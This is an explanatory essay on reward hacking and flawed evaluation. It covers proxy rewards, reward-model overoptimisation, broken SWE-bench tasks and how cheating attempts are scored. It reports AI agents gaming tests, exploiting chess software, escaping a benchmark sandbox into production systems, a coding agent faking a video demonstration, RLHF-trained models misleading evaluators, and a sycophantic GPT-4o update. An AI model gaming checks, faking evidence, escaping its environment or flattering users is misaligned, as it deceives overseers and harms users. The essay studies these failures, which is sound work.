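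For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents got larger, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway among human drivers. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and stay there. To illustrate with made-up speeds, if 21 cars all travel at 90 km/h, their average speed is 90 km/h. If 20 travel at 100 km/h and one stands still, the average rises to about 95 km/h, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

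Capabilities other than size also mattered. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out political consequences. A larger agent imposed restrictions earlier than a smaller one, which kept both intensive-care admissions and the average level of restrictions low. But it imposed them when the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues think could cause unrest.

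The proxies were plausible. Most had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, even for the trained agents that were hacking them. Only the proxy that replaced journey time with average speed had a negative correlation.

Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Larger networks did no harm there either, but longer training did. Both rewards rose early in training, and the harm appeared later.

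The researchers chose these proxies, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real objectives fail. Some of the results also count as failures only for certain principals. In the diabetes simulation, the larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk, but Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. A patient with good insurance might have welcomed the same result.

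### Optimising against a learned reward model

Developers of language models often can't write down a reward, so they train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to score well with it. Measuring the damage from too much of this training would require human judgements at every stage, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward.

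This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues held out a tenth of the comparisons and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, in some runs by reinforcement learning and in others by best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers.

They tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers, in units called nats. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, the gold reward closely followed

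$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

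Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, because the gold reward would then rise whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in those data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. Training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't seem to avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that much the same curve fits these methods.

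In one experiment by Gao and colleagues, a larger model did not exploit a proxy noticeably more than a smaller one. When they optimised a language model of 6 billion parameters, its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The harm came from more optimisation, and the model's size made little difference. The researchers tested only two sizes, though, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward.

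### Larger and newer language models

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that the risk grows directly with a model's capabilities, but recent experiments have had more mixed results.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports something like a threshold in model size. In its training environment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters finished with a hacking rate of 0.08, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, reached 0.45 to 0.50. The larger models had also learned to predict what the evaluator would accept, which the small one had hardly learned to do.

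*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend for agents that write software. More capable models showed a smaller gap between their performance on visible and held-out tests, although even the strongest had some gap. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models hacked less often, but hacking never disappeared. A reward based only on outcomes still gave the largest model the wrong incentive. The lowest hacking rate in the comparison was 11.9%, for that model with a better reward and clean data.

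These results may be compatible. A more capable model is better at finding loopholes, but it is also better at doing the task properly, so it may not need a loophole. If so, hacking should be most common on tasks the model can't do properly. In an experiment that fits this explanation, reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a chess program. They often exploited flaws in the game's software once they had inferred that their opponent was too strong to beat by legal play.

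A very capable agent can also do more damage when it hacks. Krentsel and colleagues mention agents that escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 and broke into production systems. One account called this "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". A weaker agent with the same objective would not have escaped from the isolated environment.

### Can anyone tell in advance when to stop?

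*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that even if the outcome improves before it gets worse, nobody can know beforehand when the developer should stop.

Maier and colleagues write $\xi$ for the proxy minus the true goal $G$, and rely on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi and others on what happens at the highest proxy scores. If $G$ has a heavier tail than $\xi$, optimisation stays useful. As the tail of $\xi$ gets heavier relative to that of $G$, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the loss has no limit. A developer would need to know the tail of $\xi$ to tell which case applies. But nobody can write $G$ as a formula, so according to Maier and colleagues nobody can know that tail either. They consider harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI because the proxy leaves so many things unconstrained. They therefore want to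 limit optimisation by stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

The proofs cover particular families of distributions, and the fact that nobody can write $G$ down does not by itself mean that nobody can know the tail. People can judge answers without a formula, so a developer can learn about the tail by reading a sample of answers. Sampling is difficult because tail events are rare. In the invented case with 1% fabrications, a developer who carefully read 100 ordinary answers would have a 37% chance of seeing no fabrication. If one answer in a million were fabricated, a developer would have almost no chance of finding it by reading samples, but a search through enough answers would still find it.

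Other work gives reasons for thinking that the gap often matters less. A proxy can be wrong about a great many behaviours and still do no harm if the ones it ranks highest are acceptable, as with the cleaning robot and the Riverraid agent that avoided shooting. Limiting the score also helps. If the scorer in the table could give no more than 1 point, fabrications would only tie with good answers, and even with 1,000 answers to choose from, a random pick among the winners would be good 98% of the time. (Someone would have to suspect that scores above 1 were too good to be true.)

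Many developers limit the distance instead, by penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty worked much like early stopping, because it ended the run sooner without improving the gold reward at any given distance. They also calculated that the final gold reward rises by $\beta d\log k$ if a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same.

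A limit on how far training moves a model can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a language model produces a certain string once in a trillion answers, and the reward model overrates that string by a million points. Training that makes the string appear once in 1,000 answers raises the average score by 1,000, even if the other 999 answers don't improve. Yet it moves the model only about 0.02 nats, a tenth as far as picking the better of two answers does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that policies of this kind can satisfy a KL penalty, though it says training would more likely move the model further and improve the true value too. The problem doesn't arise when the reward is bounded or light-tailed.

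The most direct reply to Maier and colleagues is a rule for how far a developer can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that, with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

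where $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given question. The reason is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. The developer knows nothing about the rest, and the best of a limited number of normal draws is only so good. The useful distance is therefore roughly $\log(pM)$. To double it, a developer has to square the number of relevant comparisons, and the possible gain then grows by only about 41%.

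Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence that growth is very slow than that it follows the square root.

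With this rule, a developer can predict how the limit changes with more data, which is more than Maier and colleagues allow. But Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to locate each peak, and a developer with real users has no gold model. The gold model also labelled the training data, so the labels had gaps and, in some runs, noise, but no specification error. For the hospital that trained its program on bills, the rule would give a safe distance for predicting cost. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own experiments, which leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

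Maier and colleagues seem right that nobody can calculate the breaking point from the proxy alone, but it doesn't follow that harm is the default. Their own remedy, a safety margin, has the same problem, because the margin has to be measured from the breaking point.

### Rising scores and worsening results

Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a higher average score than choosing from six, much as the perfect cost predictor beat the weaker one in the hospital example. A developer who monitored the score as the search grew longer would see it improve at every step, while the chance of a good answer first rose and then fell to almost nothing.

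Testing the scorer separately wouldn't necessarily help. If the pass mark is 1 point, half of the model's ordinary answers pass, and only one in 50 of those is a fabrication. A test on a random sample would correctly measure that low error rate. But when the highest-scoring answer is chosen from 1,000, it almost always passes and is almost always a fabrication. The same scorer has a much higher error rate here because the answers are selected by their scores instead of at random.

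Krentsel and colleagues define reward hacking as the special case of false acceptance in which a faulty program passes the tests and scores highest because of its fault. A program may also contain a timing fault that the tests miss by chance. But suppose an agent is rewarded for speed and removes the locks that stop two parts of the program from changing the same data at once. If the tests never exercise that situation, the program passes, and it scores highest because removing the locks makes it faster.

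Held-out tests may still help a developer choose between reward models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss were about equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. But the held-out comparisons came from the language model before optimisation, and the test doesn't show when the gold reward will start to fall.

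## When the test's own criterion is wrong

Someone who writes a test for an AI system has to turn her idea of an acceptable answer into code, a marking scheme or instructions to a grader. As when choosing an objective, she may leave something out, demand something she doesn't need, or measure a convenient substitute. The test then accepts some bad work or rejects some good work, and many benchmarks do both.

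### What the two errors do to a score

Suppose a tester would accept a share $p$ of a system's answers if she could examine them all. Her automatic test wrongly rejects a fraction $\alpha$ of the good answers and wrongly accepts a fraction $\beta$ of the bad ones. The system's score is

$$S=p(1-\alpha)+(1-p)\beta.$$

If the test rejects 20% of good answers ($\alpha$) and accepts 30% of bad ones ($\beta$), a weak system with 20% good answers scores 40%, twice what it should, and a strong one with 90% good answers scores only 75%. The 70-point difference between them shrinks to 35. A system with 60% good answers scores 60% because the errors cancel, even though the test marks 24% of its answers wrongly.

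A tester who knew $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could solve the equation for $p$. To estimate them, she needs somebody to judge a sample of answers by a better standard. She also can't assume $\beta$ is the same for every system, because a system that exploits loopholes will get more of its bad answers accepted. Suppose $\alpha$ is still 20% and two systems both score 60%. If the test accepts 5% of the first system's bad answers and 50% of the second's, then 73% of the first system's answers are good, but only 33% of the second's are.

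### Tests that reject correct repairs

Each task in SWE-bench Verified, the screened set of 500 programming tasks, comes from a fault that the developers of an open-source Python project have already repaired. A model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. That repair must pass all of the task's tests, which the model can't see. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The developers wrote many of these tests to check their own repair, but the benchmark uses them to judge the model's.

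OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported. In 59.4% of the 138 tasks, the tests or the description had flaws that made the task extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person.

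The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the description didn't. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developers chose and the description never mentions. A working repair that lacks a function with that name fails at the import. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for work that the description hadn't asked for. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy repaired three faults in one function at the same time. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

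The figure of 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. A test that rejects correct repairs makes models fail, so an audit of tasks that a model failed will find a higher share of bad tests than the whole benchmark contains. About 82 of the 138 tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the full 500 even if the other 362 have no flaws. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, had earlier been confident that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because each project's maintainers had accepted the original repair.

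The 82 flawed tasks would limit every model to a score of about 84% if they were strictly impossible, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the project in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. The strict tests therefore lower scores unevenly, because they penalize models that repair a fault in their own way but not models that remember the official repair.

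OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, labelling 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and labelled 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. One person's audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That range would not include tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

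The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 points of the 80.3% came from broken ones. Some of those had tests that checked too little, but the engineers considered this the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The model must therefore also have passed tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by reproducing the original repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

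### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Code can also pass every test and still be unfit for the project it was written for. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a small study of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

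Four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests. The researchers estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong despite passing. The researchers also excluded several other attempts because the agent had found the human solution on the internet.

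In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The repairs came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that their projects had merged, and were not told which repairs were which.

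The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human repairs. METR therefore divided the AI models' merge rates by 0.68, so that 100% matches the human repairs' rate. On this scale, the models' merge rate was about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was about 35 points. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the repairs that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Some merely broke the project's style rules, while others damaged unrelated code or didn't repair the fault.

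The maintainers' verdicts are not perfect either, since they turned down almost a third of the repairs that their own projects had accepted. They rated about 85% of the human repairs as at least 80% ready, so many of the refusals may have been about finishing touches. METR also stresses that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise. Maintainers of a large shared project need readable, well-documented code, but a principal who wants a script for one afternoon may be happy with anything that runs.

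METR found little sign of tests rejecting good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid repair for only one task. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, which is still well below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct repair, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular rejected repairs were good enough to merge. METR's figure could therefore be lower even if many tests are unfair, because a model that fails an unfair test may also have written a bad repair.

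### The database that kept only the seeds

Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* how the key-value store from the first section got its sixfold gain. They were developing Jitskit, a set of AI agents that repeatedly designs, writes and measures a database. They chose key-value stores partly because correctness is easy to check. The value returned for a name must match, byte for byte, the last value stored under it. They expected this rule to be too simple for an agent to get around.

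The benchmark computed each value from its key and a small number called a seed. After about 12 rounds without progress, the agent stored only the 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever the benchmark requested it. In Liu and colleagues' sample specification, the memory budget is 8 GB. The 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 GB, but their seeds would take up only 4 GB. A store that keeps only the seeds can therefore answer requests from memory, while one that keeps the values has to fetch many of them from a much slower disk.

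Every byte the store returned was correct, so checking millions more values from the same benchmark would have made no difference. A human reviewer, surprised by the sixfold jump, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was supposed to look up values. Liu and colleagues recommend testing with hidden random values, which the program can't recompute, and testing how the store behaves after a restart or when memory is short.

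In another run, the test data came from a real Meta system whose keys happened to be closely packed whole numbers. Databases normally use a calculation called hashing to decide where to put each item. The agent skipped this step and used the key itself as the position, which was very fast but would fail for keys such as names. Liu and colleagues first suggest scrambling the keys so that this stops working. But they consider the same code a legitimate optimisation if the eventual users' keys really will be closely packed numbers, in which case the specification should say so. Nobody can therefore tell whether the program is a cheat without also knowing what keys it will be used with.

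### Tasks that no honest system can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately make the criterion wrong by changing the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written description. In a simplified example, the description might specify a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires that 2 and 3 give 6. A program that follows the description fails, so a system can pass only by violating the description, for instance by writing a special case for 2 and 3, or by altering the test if it has access.

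No acceptable answer can pass these altered tests, so $\alpha$ is 100% in the formula for $S$ and the score comes entirely from bad work. A high score is therefore a bad result, and the researchers can tell whether a program broke the rules without reading it. This works only if the instructions make clear that the description takes priority over the tests. Otherwise a system could reasonably treat a test as a correction to the description. The rate of cheating on these tests also may not predict the rate on ordinary tasks well, because a system that can do the work properly has less reason to cheat.

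### How to count a cheat

When testers catch a system cheating, they still have to decide how to count the attempt. METR (2026) faced this decision in June while trying to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimates below, reported by R&D World, come from the same attempts.

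| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Part of the trouble is that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. But the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and that difference comes from the scoring rule.

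The usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, makes sense for measuring how much work the model will do within the rules. It may understate what the model can do, because an attempt that ended in cheating might have succeeded honestly. Counting the cheats as successes measures how long a task the model can get past the checker, which is of little use to anyone who needs the work done. Leaving them out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, the remaining attempts will make it look too capable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that leaving them out removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

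The figure of 11.3 hours also depends on METR's ability to recognise cheating, since any successful cheat it missed would count as a success. (Readers should also know that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, because METR had received confidential information.)

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long ago in tests of intelligence and personality. They use the term "construct" for the quality a test is supposed to measure, and say that a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores justify conclusions about that quality. The same test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. Even with every flawed task removed, SWE-bench Verified might be better at measuring whether a model can make a bug go away than how much work the model would save a maintainer.

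*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about language-model benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The other 84% give readers little help in judging whether one model's lead over another is more than luck.

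Better statistics would not establish construct validity, though. For a score of 80% on 500 independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. That margin doesn't account for the 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI found, which could change a score by as much as 16 points. In the six months before OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. That gain would probably be statistically significant in a simple test, but the result wouldn't show whether the models had become better at programming or had seen more of the answers in training.

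### Two checks with the same blind spot

An obvious remedy for an unreliable check is to add a second one. Suppose each of two checks misses 30% of the faults in a program. Together they miss

$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=\Pr(A\text{ misses})\times\Pr(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses}).$$

Suppose checks $A$ and $B$ each miss 30% of faults. If they make their mistakes independently, together they miss $0.3\times0.3$, or 9%. Now suppose both checks come from the same mistaken specification, and the faults they miss are the ones it fails to forbid. Then $B$ misses every fault that $A$ misses, so the pair still misses 30%. The missing storage requirement for the key-value store was a gap of this kind.

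Many pairs of checks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 20% of the faults break a requirement that nobody wrote down, so that no check based on the specification can find them, and each check independently misses one in eight of the others. A single check again misses 30%, but $n$ checks together miss

$$0.2+0.8\times\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^n.$$

Two checks miss about 21%, and a thousand would still miss 20%. Three fully independent checks with the same individual error rate would miss less than 3%.

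Shared blind spots can also make the results look better than they would if the blind spots were independent. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and software inspectors have borrowed the method to estimate the number of faults in a program. If two reviewers find $a$ and $b$ faults, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is $ab/m$. Suppose a program has 100 faults and each reviewer finds 70. Independent reviewers will have about 49 in common, so the formula gives about 100. Reviewers with the same blind spot will find the same 70, so the formula gives 70, which suggests that nothing is left to find even though 30 faults remain.

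The same reasoning applies when language models grade answers or review code. If a marking scheme gives high marks to confident-sounding answers whether or not they are true, ten graders that follow it faithfully will all make the same mistake. Using ten different models would help with careless errors, but it wouldn't correct the scheme.

A reviewing agent has one advantage over an ordinary test, because it can use general knowledge that isn't in the specification. Jitskit's auditor agent regularly checks the code for behaviour that passes the tests but defeats their purpose, then writes new tests to stop it. Liu and colleagues compared Jitskit with Claude Code on its own, using the same underlying model, specifications and number of rounds. Claude Code either cheated or produced slower stores. In one case it truncated every value to a fixed length, and in another it postponed part of the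 work until after the timed phase. The comparison removed the planner and the critic as well as the auditor, so it doesn't show how much the auditor contributed. An auditor built on the same model as the programmer may also fail to question assumptions the two share.

In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the AI-assisted review and the engineers differed most on tests that check too little and so let bad work through. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with about 30 (4.1%) in the AI-assisted review. The true count is unknown, but if the engineers' figures are right, the AI-assisted review missed many of these tests.

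Both reviews also looked only at the 286 tasks that the automatic filter had flagged, so neither could find broken tasks that the filter missed. If it missed a fifth of them, both counts are too low by a fifth. The filter may be especially likely to miss lenient tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts bad work produces fewer failures.

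## When people watching the system notice a bad objective

Testers usually see more than a score. They watch the robot, read the answers or use the product, and they may be appalled by something that the test counts as a success. This is the main objection to the claim that testing can't reveal a bad objective, and it is partly right. A tester reacts according to what she wants, so she applies a criterion that isn't in the stated objective. A human reviewer caught the key-value store that kept only the seeds in this way, after it had passed every automatic check.

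A reaction like that will stop a bad system only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The bad behaviour occurs in the cases that people test.
2. The people watching can see it.
3. They recognise it as bad.
4. Whoever decides on release gives their judgement enough weight against good scores.

The chance of stopping the system is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. If each is 80%, the chance is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. More testing makes the behaviour more likely to appear, but someone who reads only a sample can easily miss a rare fault, as with the fabricated answers.

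### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case in which all four conditions held. In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course. They earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress towards the finish. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect how well someone raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems.

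Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more than human players on average. Anyone who saw only the benchmark result would have concluded that it was an excellent racer.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to a badly designed shaping reward, which is a reward for steps along the way to a goal. Because the targets reappear, the agent gets a reward for hitting them on every lap. Designers can avoid the problem by giving every position $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and giving the agent a reward of $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The total reward for a lap that ends where it began is then zero (ignoring any discount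 for later rewards).

Anyone who watched the agent and knew what a race is could see that it was circling instead of racing. The result was a figure in an internal benchmark, so nobody had much reason to defend it. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback during training might have prevented the circling.

### Faults that don't show

A doctor who reviewed the care-management algorithm's choices one patient at a time would probably have seen nothing odd, because the fault appears only when someone compares groups of patients. In other cases, people miss an obvious fault because they are looking at the wrong thing.

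In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find which change to a program had introduced a fault. After several clearly wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. He still felt that something was wrong, so he repeated the steps by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the demonstration. A less suspicious developer would have accepted the video as proof.

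### Wrong answers that look right

People can also examine a bad answer and still approve it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model against a reward model that has learned from people's judgements. If people overrate confident answers, the reward model will probably overrate them too, and the finished language model may exploit the same weakness in whoever checks its work.

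Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on real evaluators. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one specific to the task and one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly tried a few simple cases.

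The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, and 10 students of computing or electronics, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after | Rise in approval of all outputs |
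|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

After training, the outputs were hardly more correct, and in the first row the evaluators misjudged more than half of them. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one example, a program from after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easier to find because the program was tidier. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way.

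Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later went through the training code and found that, in the question task, it cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), from an average of about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it rated 86 to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

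They then fixed the setup for the general reward model by giving both programs the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose. They did not test the other two setups or repeat the human study.

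According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's group replied that they limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators don't have time to read long texts either. That is a fair reason for hiding the passage from the reward model, but a much weaker one for hiding most of it from the model that has to answer. The experiment still shows that careful people can become worse at judging a system after it is trained, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

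Chandna and colleagues found the fault by noticing odd behaviour, which somewhat supports the objection to the thesis. Each of their copies of the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The reward was rising, as it should, but the repeated letters bothered them, so they looked at the code.

Later work on persuasion supports the general worry. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding language models only for how far they shifted someone's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. A reward that also depended on how the model persuaded people, together with guidance on strategy and a better starting model, improved both its conduct and its persuasiveness. But rewarding persuasion gives a model a more direct incentive to mislead than asking people which answer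 is correct.

Subtle deception is hard to identify, even for people looking for it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers classified the tactics that people and language models used when trying to persuade someone, sometimes of a falsehood. The judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. But only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement but no false one, so checking the facts would usually have found a false statement.

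### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, even though some of its testers sensed that something was wrong with it. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

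Sycophancy here means trying to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's good. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

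Before the release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run it on prepared sets of questions. The small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

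OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the new mix of rewards worked against that requirement and no release test checked for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between vague unease and good numbers, and it launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

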